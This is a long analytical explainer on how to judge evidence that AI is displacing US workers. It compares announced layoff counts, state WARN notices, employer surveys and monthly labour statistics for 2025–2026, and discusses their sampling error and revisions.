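Most layoffs don't appear in Challenger's count. There were about 1.8 million layoffs a month in 2025 according to official statistics, while Challenger counted 1.2 million announced cuts in the whole year.

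AI-attributed cuts averaged about 5,000 a month from January to November 2025, or 0.3% of official layoffs. In the same months of 2026, they averaged about 12,900. That would be 0.7% of official layoffs if official layoffs continued at their 2025 pace, or 0.8% if official layoffs fell to 1.6 million a month.

These percentages give a sense of scale, but the two series don't measure the same thing:

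- The official series counts people who have already lost their jobs. Challenger counts plans, including some for future years and some that companies will carry out without layoffs.
- Official layoffs include firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs, which have little to do with AI.
- The official series estimates layoffs at employers of all sizes. Challenger's count leaves out jobs that companies eliminate a few at a time.

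The first difference makes AI's share of layoffs look too large, and the third makes it look too small. A design studio that dismisses two illustrators after buying an image generator usually won't announce the layoffs, so the calculation counts them as unrelated to AI. Applying the 21% share to all 1.8 million monthly layoffs would be an even bigger mistake, because it would assume that restaurants and building firms blame AI as often as the large companies whose announcements make the news.

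Nobody knows what the share would be if every employer gave a reason. But the announced cuts attributed to AI are too few to have much effect on national layoffs. Even the record 38,579 in May 2026 equaled only about 2% of a typical month's layoffs in 2025. If AI has already had a large national effect, most of it must be in unannounced cuts or jobs that employers never filled.

### What employers tell state governments

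Layoff notices could be used to check what companies say in public. American employers planning a mass layoff generally have to warn workers and the authorities under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act or a state version of it. New York requires at least 90 days' notice. Since March 2025 the state's form has included a checkbox about automation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

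The form asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. The question is broad because it covers older kinds of automation and doesn't require technology to be the main cause.

No employer ticked the box in the first year. New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* If AI's share had matched that in Challenger's national count for 2025, AI would have accounted for nearly 1,300 of those workers.

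AI may have played no part in these layoffs. AI-attributed cuts tend to come from a few large companies, so a group of 162 employers could include none of those companies by chance. But National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) also identifies weaknesses in the form. The state added the question without changing the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The form also doesn't define "technological innovation or automation", and some employers may think the question applies only when technology is the sole cause.

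Employers may also prefer not to disclose AI's role in layoffs. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) raised this possibility before the state had added the question. Talking about AI may please investors, but employers gain no similar benefit from reporting it to a state labour department. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

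The zero is therefore weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs in New York. It is better evidence that employers' answers depend on who is asking. Comparing each company's public statements with its own notices would test this more firmly. If a company tells investors that AI allowed it to cut 500 jobs in New York but leaves the box blank on its notice for those jobs, at least one of the two accounts is misleading or incomplete.

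Other states are adopting similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish quarterly summaries. Even accurate notices would leave out small layoffs and jobs that employers never refill.

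New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would provide some of this missing information. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), it would require publicly traded companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees, to report every year how many workers AI had displaced and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it, along with the jobs AI had created. In late August the bill's supporters were still urging the governor to sign it. The figures would still depend on employers' judgment of what AI had caused.

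### Gross losses and net effects

Layoff counts measure gross job losses, without subtracting the jobs gained. If AI eliminates 100 call-centre jobs and creates 150 jobs building data centres, the gross loss is 100 jobs and the net effect is a gain of 50. But the call-centre workers may still be unemployed, because few of them are trained for construction jobs such as electrical work.

Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction.

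As Lichtenberg points out, the layoff and construction figures aren't comparable, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The layoff figure is only a count of announcements. The construction figure is an estimate of how far employment has risen above its trend, so it depends on the trend chosen. Neither includes jobs gained elsewhere, such as in factories that make computer equipment.

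The construction jobs are also temporary. An electrician's job on a data centre ends when the building is finished, so construction employment will stay this high only if companies keep starting new projects. If software permanently takes over customer service work, those jobs won't return when the building boom ends. The construction figure is good evidence that AI spending currently supports many jobs, but it is little help in judging whether AI will reduce office work in the long run.

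Goldman's layoff total is also almost 15,000 higher than Challenger's for nearly the same period. Goldman's figure is 208,000 through October 2026, while Challenger had counted 193,226 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 through that month. Challenger's later total of 214,218 is closer to Goldman's only because it includes November.

Challenger and Goldman most likely reach different totals because they classify unclear announcements differently. Adding the 20,219 "possibly AI" cuts from 2025 would bring Challenger's total to about 213,000, so Goldman would need to count only some of those cuts to reach 208,000. The two counts were almost identical for October 2026, at about 1,200 each, which suggests the gap comes from particular earlier announcements.

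Goldman has also modelled AI's net effect, and in June 2026 it estimated that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month. At that pace, the loss would be about 132,000 jobs a year, less than 0.1% of the roughly 158 million on American payrolls. The losses would be much more noticeable in marketing, graphic design and customer service, where Goldman sees AI holding employment down.

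## Judging surveys of firms and executives

Layoff counts miss small cuts and jobs that employers never fill. Surveys can ask about both, but their results on AI and jobs vary widely. Over the winter of 2025–26, about 2% of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Mercer, which NDTV reported, 99% of executives expected AI to cause at least some job losses within two years. These results are compatible because the Census Bureau asked what had already happened at each business, while Mercer asked what executives expected. Mercer's 99% could also include executives who expected very few losses.

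### What to check first

A survey's value as evidence depends on who answered, whether the percentages count firms or workers, whether the question is about the past or the future, and who paid for the survey.

The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at billion-dollar companies. Of those who had tried AI or similar automation, 80% reported workforce reductions, according to Fortune (2026). Companies this large are a small and unusual group. They cut jobs somewhere in most years, so many of those reporting reductions would probably have made cuts without AI.

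A large share of firms can plan job cuts that add up to a small share of jobs. In a survey of corporate finance chiefs by Duke University and the Atlanta and Richmond Feds, reported by Fortune (2026) in March, 44% of firms planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026, but the planned cuts came to only 0.4% of jobs, or about 502,000. A company with 10,000 employees counts towards the 44% even if it plans to cut only five jobs.

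The period a survey asks about matters just as much, because a reporter could write an alarming story or a reassuring one from the same firm's surveys. In early 2026, the accounting firm KPMG found that more American chief executives expected AI to make them hire than fire that year, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). In KPMG's global survey the previous summer, 35% of respondents planned reductions "in some areas" over two to five years.

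Many surveys of executives come from companies that sell AI advice or training. That business interest can influence which questions the sponsor asks and which result it puts in the headline, even if the answers are accurate.

### Why 20% of firms can employ most workers

Suppose an economy has eight firms with 10 workers each and two with 160 each, and only the two large firms use AI. A survey that counts every firm equally will report that 20% of firms use AI. One that weights firms by employment will report 80%, because the two large firms employ 320 of the 400 workers.

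The real gap is smaller, because some small firms use AI and many large ones don't. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees.

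The employment-weighted figure is more useful for judging how many jobs AI could affect, but it isn't the share of workers who use AI. If one accountant at a company of 5,000 uses AI, all 5,000 employees may count toward the figure.

### The Census Bureau's business survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best source on American firms in general, because it covers employers of every size in almost every industry. Its sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, and the Bureau asks each to respond every 12 weeks for a year. About 117,000 answered the extra questions on AI that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, a response rate of around 10%, according to Bonney and colleagues. Even a sample this large can mislead if firms interested in AI are more likely to reply.

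The Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. About 5% of firms reported any effect, split almost evenly between gains and losses, and that share didn't grow even though far more firms were using AI. By the second survey 18% of firms were using AI, so at most about one in nine of them had cut jobs because of it.

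When equal numbers of firms report increases and decreases, the total numbers of jobs gained and lost can still differ. A firm that adds two people and a firm that drops 200 count as one increase and one decrease. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar across firm sizes, which makes a large imbalance in jobs less likely, but the question doesn't cover how many jobs each firm gained or lost.

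Managers answering the survey must also estimate how many people their firm would employ without AI. Suppose a firm has 50 employees and would have hired two more without AI. AI has reduced its employment by two, but a manager who sees that the payroll is still 50 may well answer "no change". A manager may also give that answer if the firm replaces two junior employees with two experienced ones. The survey is therefore much better evidence against widespread dismissals than against a fall in entry-level hiring.

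Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report a decrease in employment if they used AI in more business functions or had invested more in their operations to use it. This is only a correlation, and a firm that wanted to cut costs anyway might both expand its use of AI and cut jobs. Most firms that used AI did so in limited ways, with 57% using it in three or fewer functions and 66% using it only to help with tasks that people still do.

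### How a change of wording nearly doubled AI use

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking whether they used AI in any of their "business functions". A restaurant that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in December.

Measured AI use jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the change in the question's wording. It cites European data in which the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The government shutdown also stopped data collection between the two questions, from 1 October to 13 November (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*). Some firms may have started using AI in that time, but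 six weeks of ordinary growth would have added very little.

The latest figure is 25.0%, according to Lichtenberg. Under the new wording, AI use grew by a little under half, from 17%. Comparing the latest figure with the 10% recorded under the old wording in autumn 2025 would wrongly suggest that use grew two and a half times in a year. A false surge in AI use just as hiring weakened would look like evidence that AI caused the slowdown.

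### The New York Fed's regional survey

The New York Fed asks more specific questions about what firms did with their staff. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), published on its Liberty Street Economics blog, reports the results of its August 2025 survey of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. The survey found that 40% of service firms and 26% of manufacturers used AI, not counting those that used it only to search for information.

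Among the service firms that used AI, 1% had laid people off because of it in the previous six months. Another 12% had hired fewer people, 11% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturer reported AI layoffs. These percentages are easy to misquote because they apply only to AI users. Of all service firms, 0.4% had laid people off because of AI and about 5% had hired fewer people.

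The survey usefully separates hiring from layoffs, and it suggests that effects on hiring are much more common. Both the reductions and the additions were mostly in jobs that require a degree. Its weakness is that it covers only firms that use AI in one region. The share of those service firms reporting AI layoffs fell from 10% to 1% in a year while AI use was spreading, which probably reflects a small sample as much as any real change.

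*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI use had risen to more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers in the New York Fed's surveys. It also reports that layoffs were still uncommon and retraining was still the main response. If AI use by itself led quickly to layoffs, they should have appeared in these surveys.

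### The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives

The Atlanta Fed surveys about 1,000 senior executives at American firms every month. In November 2025 it asked them about AI, and researchers in Britain, Germany and Australia asked executives there matching questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines the answers of nearly 6,000 firms. Research foundations and a British public funding body paid for the work.

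This is a careful survey. Atlanta Fed staff verify respondents' identities and don't pay them, so people have little reason to pose as executives. Respondents' forecasts of their own sales and employment have closely matched later results, but nobody can check how much of any change came from AI.

Of the American executives, 89% said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment over the past three years. Yotzov and colleagues estimated an average employment loss of 0.09% for the US, counting each small change as 2.5% and each change above 5% as 7.5%. This method would understate drastic cuts, since a firm that halved its staff would count the same as one that cut 6%, but such cuts would have to be fairly common to change the average much.

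The same executives expected AI to reduce employment by 1.2% over the next three years. Across the four countries, the average was 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the firms in Britain that expected reductions how they would make them. The firms said about two thirds of the total would come from hiring fewer people.

A loss of 1.2% over three years is 0.4% a year, the same rate that the finance chiefs planned for 2026. American employment grew by only 181,000 in 2025, so a loss of 502,000 jobs, which Fortune called "a rounding error" against the whole workforce, would have more than cancelled that year's growth if nothing had offset it. Hiring by firms that don't exist yet might offset such a loss, and neither estimate includes it. Cheaper products could also increase demand elsewhere.

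The survey also shows how much definitions matter. It found that 78% of American firms used AI, while the Census Bureau found 18%. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and machine learning. Such a list helps people remember what their firms use, and it counts tools much older than ChatGPT. SIEPR also describes the Atlanta Fed's series as weighted by employment, unlike the Census figure.

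### The Harvard Business Review survey on cuts made in anticipation

In December 2025 Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and presented the results in Harvard Business Review. People often cite the survey as evidence that companies are cutting jobs because of what they hope AI will do. According to the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), 2% of organisations had made large cuts tied to AI they had put to use, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI.

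Reports of the survey differ on these numbers. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* says that 90% had reduced or frozen hiring and 60% had reduced headcount. CFOtech Asia's *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (2026) gives the hiring figure as "almost 60%". The most likely explanation is that about 60% reported cutting headcount, another 30% only slowed their hiring, and some accounts merged the two groups.

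The "thirty times" in the headline comes from dividing 60% by 2%. The comparison is unfair because the 2% covers only large cuts, while the 60% covers cuts of any size. The 60% also includes planned cuts, according to a passage of the report that HCAMag quotes, so the headline's phrase "cut headcount" isn't accurate for all these companies.

The sponsor has an interest too. Davenport and Srinivasan founded the Return on AI Institute, which advises companies on AI. Scaled Agile, which sells training, sponsors the institute, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet*. The report recommends that companies measure AI's value more carefully and train their leaders, and both organisations sell that kind of help.

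These results are hard to reconcile with the Atlanta Fed's. If most firms had cut jobs because of AI, many more than a tenth of American executives should have reported an effect. Some executives may not count cuts made in anticipation of AI as an effect of it, and the two samples differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey supports Cappelli's view that some companies cut jobs before the technology works, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many do so.

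### A weak survey

In November 2026, ResumeTemplates.com, a website for job seekers, had the online polling company Pollfish survey 1,000 managers at American companies with more than 100 employees. EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) reported that 56% expected their employer to cut staff in the first half of 2027, and that 41% of those managers named AI or automation as a reason.

The 41% who cited AI are only about 23% of all the managers. Managers could choose several reasons, and slightly more chose weak sales or a downturn, so AI may have been a minor reason for many who cited it. The 56% is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it includes 35% who called cuts only "probable", and a company with hundreds of employees could easily dismiss someone in any six months.

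The biggest problem is who answered. We have only the managers' word that they knew their employer's staffing plans. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups such as executives. Pollfish's respondents may not have been impostors, but a poll like this needs a way to exclude them. And a site that offers CV templates benefits when people worry about losing their jobs.

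EconoTimes handled the poll well. Readers could learn almost nothing about AI from the bare finding that more than half of managers expect layoffs, and EconoTimes stated that the poll did not measure job losses caused by AI. It also noted that announced job cuts were running 44% below the previous year.

### Why executives expect cuts that they don't report

The consulting firm McKinsey asked people at organisations that use AI what they expected, and asked again a year later. The table shows the results, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), beside those of two other surveys.

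| What respondents forecast | Expected | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs due to AI at service firms using it (Liberty Street Economics) | About 13% of firms, in 2024 | 1%, in 2025 |
| A smaller workforce because of AI (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 32% of respondents, in 2025 | 14%, in 2026 |
| A larger workforce because of AI (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 13% of respondents, in 2025 | 8%, in 2026 |
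| Use of AI by American firms (Lichtenberg) | About 22.7%, six months earlier | 25.0%, in late 2026 |

The New York Fed comparison is weaker than it looks because its two figures cover different periods. Firms surveyed in August 2024 were forecasting the six months to February 2025, while firms surveyed in August 2025 were describing the six months after that. McKinsey's comparison is better because its periods nearly match and answers from the 552 people who responded in both years showed the same pattern. But McKinsey surveys staff at all levels, and some of them may not know why their employer's headcount changed.

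Firms now use AI slightly more than they predicted, and in early 2025 their forecasts of use were about right, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). So slower adoption than planned can't explain why firms made fewer job cuts than expected. They seem to have overestimated how soon using AI would change the number of people they need, which would also explain why fewer organisations than expected added staff. KPMG's American chief executive, Tim Walsh, told Axios that most companies couldn't yet see a return on their AI spending and that revising how work is done takes time.

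Another reason may be that the expected cuts are small. For a firm with 100 employees, a loss of 1.2% over three years is about one job. An executive could predict that AI will save one position, then hardly notice when someone leaves and isn't replaced. Some firms that report "no effect" could therefore have had small effects of the kind executives forecast.

Executives' expectations have also become more negative, although they still report almost no cuts. In Britain, the expected three-year job loss grew from 0.8% to 1.4% during 2025, and the share of McKinsey's respondents who expect a smaller workforce within a year rose to 39%. Executives may be responding to better AI models, or to a year of headlines about AI layoffs. American employees who answered the same questions as the executives expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

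If McKinsey's respondents overestimate by as much as they did last time, about 17% will report a smaller workforce in 2027, up from 14% in 2026 but far short of a majority. The executives' three-year forecasts run to late 2028, but they can be tested sooner because Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year. If the expected American cuts come at an even pace, the average loss executives report should grow from 0.09% to roughly 0.5% by the end of 2026.

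## Reading the monthly jobs figures

Executives can only estimate how AI has affected their payrolls. The official monthly statistics avoid that problem by counting jobs, hires and layoffs regardless of cause, so none of the main American series records AI as a reason. They are still the best check on whether a general wave of job losses has begun, because a wave that large would soon show up in them. As of early December 2026, they showed few layoffs, slow hiring and lower unemployment than a year before. That is hard to reconcile with a general wave, but the loss of a few hundred thousand jobs could easily go unnoticed in the same figures.

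### What each series counts

| Series | Source of the figures | What it counts | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll survey | About 119,000 businesses and public bodies, monthly | Jobs on employers' payrolls | Whether the jobs are junior or senior |
| Household survey | About 60,000 households, monthly | People with work, people looking for it, and everyone else | Small changes, because the sample is small |
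| Job openings and turnover survey (JOLTS) | About 21,000 workplaces, monthly | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs | Workers' ages and occupations |
| Unemployment claims | Applications to state governments, weekly | New applications for unemployment benefit | Jobs that employers never filled |

Most news reports lead with the number of jobs gained or lost, which comes from the payroll survey. The employers in its sample account for about 26% of all payroll jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The survey counts jobs, not people, so someone with two employers counts twice. It also leaves out most of the self-employed, such as a freelance illustrator who loses clients to an image generator.

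The unemployment rate comes from the household survey. People count as unemployed if they have no work, are available for it and have looked for it in the past four weeks, whether or not they receive benefits. A graduate who gives up looking therefore drops out of the unemployment count without having found a job.

JOLTS counts agency and outsourced staff at the firm that employs them. If a bank replaces an outsourced call centre with software, any layoffs appear at the outsourcing company, not at the bank. JOLTS is also a poor check on the payroll survey, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts the JOLTS figures to keep hires minus separations close to payroll growth.

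Unemployment benefit claims are the quickest sign of rising layoffs, and they have no sampling error because they are a count of actual applications. But some laid-off workers don't apply, or wait until their severance pay runs out, and people who have never had a job usually can't claim.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The table uses releases from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. October's turnover rates come from *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026), and November's figures come from *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Some of the hiring and layoff rates are approximate because they are rounded counts divided by the number of payroll jobs. July's payroll change is calculated from the published three-month averages.

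| Period | Monthly change in payroll jobs | Unemployment rate | Hires rate | Layoff rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | +15,000 | Rose from 4.0% to 4.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| October 2025 | −140,000 | No data | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| December 2025 | +48,000 | 4.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| January 2026 | +130,000 | 4.3% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| July 2026 | About −9,000 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| September–October 2026 | About +74,000 | 4.2%, then 4.1% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
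| November 2026 | −6,000 | 4.0% | Not yet published | Not yet published |

Most of these measures improved in 2026, while AI-attributed job cuts more than doubled. Payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 a month in the year before November 2026, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). That is slow by past standards, but much faster than in 2025.

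Claims also fell. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that they averaged 195,000 a week over the four weeks to 7 November, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest level in the series' history. Claims in the last of those weeks totalled 200,000, compared with 228,000 in the same week of 2025.

Employers laid off or discharged about 1.9 million people in October 2025 and 1.6 million in September 2026. The difference, about 300,000, is more than twenty times the average number of AI-attributed cuts announced each month in 2026. Even if each of those cuts led to an extra layoff, other factors reduced layoffs by far more.

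The hiring figures are weaker. The hires rate fell to 3.1% in February 2026, as low as in April 2020, when the pandemic had shut much of the economy. AI can't explain much of that month's drop. Employers made 498,000 fewer hires than in January, including 178,000 fewer in hotels and restaurants and 88,000 fewer in construction. Professional and business services, which include many office jobs, made 154,000 fewer, but hires in finance and insurance rose. By September the rate had recovered only to its January level of 3.4%.

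In October 2026 job openings rose most in some of the fields that seem most exposed to AI. Irwin reports 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance than in September, and 108,000 more in professional and business services. Payrolls in professional and business services had also grown by 269,000 in a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But employment in insurance had fallen for 13 months in a row by November, as Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, notes in Carbonaro (2026), *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. Industry totals like these can't show whether AI is replacing particular kinds of worker, because an insurer employs cleaners as well as claims handlers.

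The household survey also records how unemployed people came to be looking for work. The number of unemployed people rose by about 916,000 between January and November 2025. People returning to the job market made up about half of the increase, people who had lost a job or finished a temporary one about a third, and first-time job seekers about an eighth, far below the 85% that Oxford Economics estimated for new entrants over an earlier period. By October 2026 the number of unemployed people who had lost jobs had fallen by about 390,000, while first-time seekers still numbered almost 780,000. This looks more like continuing trouble getting a first job than a wave of dismissals. However, the estimates for such small groups are rough, and many first-time seekers are teenagers looking for work in shops and restaurants.

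Payrolls had their worst month of 2025 in October because government employment fell by 153,000, while private employers added 13,000 jobs. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Employment and the Unemployment Rate Rose in November* (2025) had already noted in December that government losses more than explained the fall. Federal employment dropped by 327,000 between October 2024 and January 2026, partly because staff had accepted an offer to resign and leave later. Amazon and UPS also announced job cuts in October, but Amazon's could hardly have appeared in that month's figures, since the survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th and the company announced its cuts on the 28th.

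### Sampling error and revisions

The November 2026 jobs report showed a loss of 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Olu Sonola of the rating agency Fitch called it "a shocker of a jobs report", according to Carbonaro. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the margin of error on a monthly payroll change at about 122,000 either way, at 90% confidence. The true figure could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the gain analysts expected.

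Averaging several months helps, but the average can still change sharply from one month to the next. In early November the three-month average was 137,000 jobs a month. A month later it was 47,000, after one weak report and revisions that removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures.

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month. That is less than a tenth of the margin of error in the monthly payroll figure, so even if the estimate is right, nobody could find the effect in a single month's figure. The household survey is even less sensitive, and can reliably detect only monthly employment changes of about 650,000 or more. The unemployment rate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so its fall from 4.1% to 4.0% in November may not be real. The larger fall, from 4.5% a year earlier, is more likely to be real.

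The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each payroll estimate twice as late replies come in. Once a year it also makes a larger correction, the benchmark revision, by comparing the survey with the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance. That correction caused the steep cut in the estimate of 2025 job growth. The bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the error at 862,000 jobs as of March 2025, or 0.5% of employment, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. Even an average error is more than twice Goldman's estimate of AI job losses for a whole year.

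The revision also moved the apparent start of the slowdown earlier. The corrected number of jobs for December 2025 was 1.03 million lower than the original estimate, and about 626,000 of that difference dated from before 2025. The estimate of job growth in 2024 fell from 2 million to 1.45 million, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. Job growth was therefore weaker than first estimated even before large companies began to blame AI for cuts. That counts against treating the 2025 announcements as the start of the slowdown, although it doesn't rule out an earlier effect of AI.

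Benchmark revisions are routine, as Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025* explains, though they are rarely this large. The next one looks small, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated in August 2026 that payrolls for March 2026 were only 79,000 too high. Job growth since March 2026 hasn't been benchmarked, so the improvement later that year is less certain than the weakness of 2025.

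### The gap left by the shutdown

The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not conduct the household survey for October 2025 because of the government shutdown that autumn, so there is no unemployment rate for that month. It could still collect October's payroll figures because employers keep records, but it published them only in mid-December, with November's. JOLTS data for September were partial, according to Continuum Economics' *U.S. September/October JOLTS report*.

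When publication of the unemployment rate resumed in December, the rate seemed to have jumped from 4.4% in September to 4.6% in November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later lowered November's rate to 4.5%, which makes the rise too small to distinguish from sampling error. Unemployment had already risen from 4.0% in January to 4.4% in September, well before the big layoff announcements of late October. Because October's rate is missing, nobody can say whether any further rise came before or after those announcements.

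### Lower immigration and the number of jobs needed

Payrolls and unemployment both fell in November 2026, a rare combination. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, found only one earlier quarter since 2000 in which unemployment fell despite such weak job growth. He suggests that a shrinking population may explain the combination.

The number of new jobs needed to hold unemployment steady depends on how fast the labour force grows. Suppose the adult population grows by 100,000 a month, 62% of adults work or look for work, and 96% of those have jobs. Employers then need to add about 60,000 jobs a month. If lower immigration halves population growth, they need to add only about 30,000. If retirement also takes 30,000 people a month out of the labour force, they need to add almost none. *'Welcome to the new zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that some economists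 think the United States has reached about that point.

Lower immigration means the economy needs fewer new jobs, so a month without job growth, once a sign of trouble, may now be roughly normal. Reports that treat such a month as evidence of AI displacement are using an outdated standard. But lower immigration can't explain all of the weakness in 2025. Unemployment rose that year, so employers were adding fewer jobs than the labour force needed, even if it needed few.

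Some of the evidence for a shrinking workforce is also weaker than it looks. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year to November 2026, which matches the difference between about 170.5 million people and the 171.5 million first reported for November 2025. The Census Bureau's *CPS Dataset Revision Archive Footnotes* (2026) records that the household survey switched to new population estimates between those dates, with the January data. The switch probably accounts for much of the fall, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics described the share of adults in the labour force as little changed since January, even though it was 62.5% in January on the old estimates and 61.9% in October on the new ones. On the new estimates, the labour force grew by 1.3 million between June and October.

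The household survey isn't a good measure of population growth because it takes its population totals from Census Bureau estimates, which put adult population growth at 128,000 in October 2026. If immigration has fallen faster than those estimates allow for, the survey will overstate the numbers of people working and looking for work. The unemployment rate is less affected because it is a ratio, and both of its parts would be overstated.

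Annual wage growth slowed from 3.7% in January 2026 to 3.0% in November, below inflation. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics argues in Rainey's article that few idle people are left to hire, but if that were the only reason for slow hiring, employers should be bidding up pay. Their demand for workers must therefore be soft too. AI could be one reason for that, but the wage figures can't separate it from other causes.

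### How jobs can disappear without layoffs

Record-low unemployment claims are not strong evidence against displacement, because employers can also cut jobs by hiring less. Simple arithmetic shows how many jobs they can cut this way.

Suppose 1,000 people work in junior jobs. Each month 3% of them leave or win promotion, and employers hire enough beginners to replace them. If monthly hiring then drops from 3% of the group to 2.5%, 30 people go in the first month and 25 arrive, leaving 995. The group shrinks by 0.5% every month after that:

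1,000 × 0.995¹² ≈ 942

The group is almost 6% smaller after a year and would be about 17% smaller after three. Nobody has lost a job, so unemployment claims don't rise and JOLTS shows no layoffs. JOLTS also leaves out promotions within a workplace, so it wouldn't count some moves out of junior jobs.

The fall in hiring could be just as hard to see. If 5 million people across the country worked in such jobs, the same change would remove about 290,000 of the jobs in a year, or 24,000 a month, which is well within the payroll survey's margin of error. Hires would fall by about 25,000 a month out of 5.4 million. That would lower the national hires rate from 3.40% to 3.38%, and both would be published as 3.4%.

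But a fall in hiring doesn't always mean that jobs are disappearing. If the junior workers become nervous about changing jobs and only 2.5% of them leave each month, employers can keep all 1,000 jobs filled by hiring 2.5%. Over a year they would hire 300 people instead of 360, leaving the 60 who miss out worse off. Something like this happened nationally in 2025, when hires fell by 1.5 million and quits by 1.3 million. The quits rate was still only 2.1% in October 2026, according to Irwin.

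Low hiring is therefore consistent with both displacement in some occupations and people staying in their jobs. Distinguishing between the two requires employment figures for each occupation and age group, which the national totals don't provide.

### Whether output per hour has sped up

Productivity figures offer a different test. If software did the work of many people, output per hour should grow faster, whether jobs disappeared through layoffs or through slower hiring.

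If AI replaced one in 50 US workers over a year (more than 3 million jobs) and total output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about 2% on top of its usual growth. An increase that large would be hard to miss if it lasted. At Goldman's estimate of 132,000 jobs a year, the increase would be less than 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to notice. This test can therefore provide evidence against a very large wave of job losses, but it is almost useless for detecting or ruling out a small one.

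The monthly jobs report supplies half of the calculation, the number of hours worked. Total hours in private payroll jobs rose by 1.3% between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nearly half of that rise came from an increase in the average working week from 34.2 to 34.4 hours. Employers were using more labour than a year earlier, although AI may have limited the increase.

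The implications for productivity depend on how fast output grew. If private output grew by 2.4% over the same year, output per hour rose by only about 1.1%. If it grew by 4%, output per hour rose by about 2.7%. The 2.4% figure is Goldman's forecast for growth in the whole economy in 2027. In January 2026, Oxford Economics saw no acceleration in productivity growth. Rainey reports that Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas was more positive in December, describing a "new normal" of slow job growth in which productivity "takes up more of the slack".

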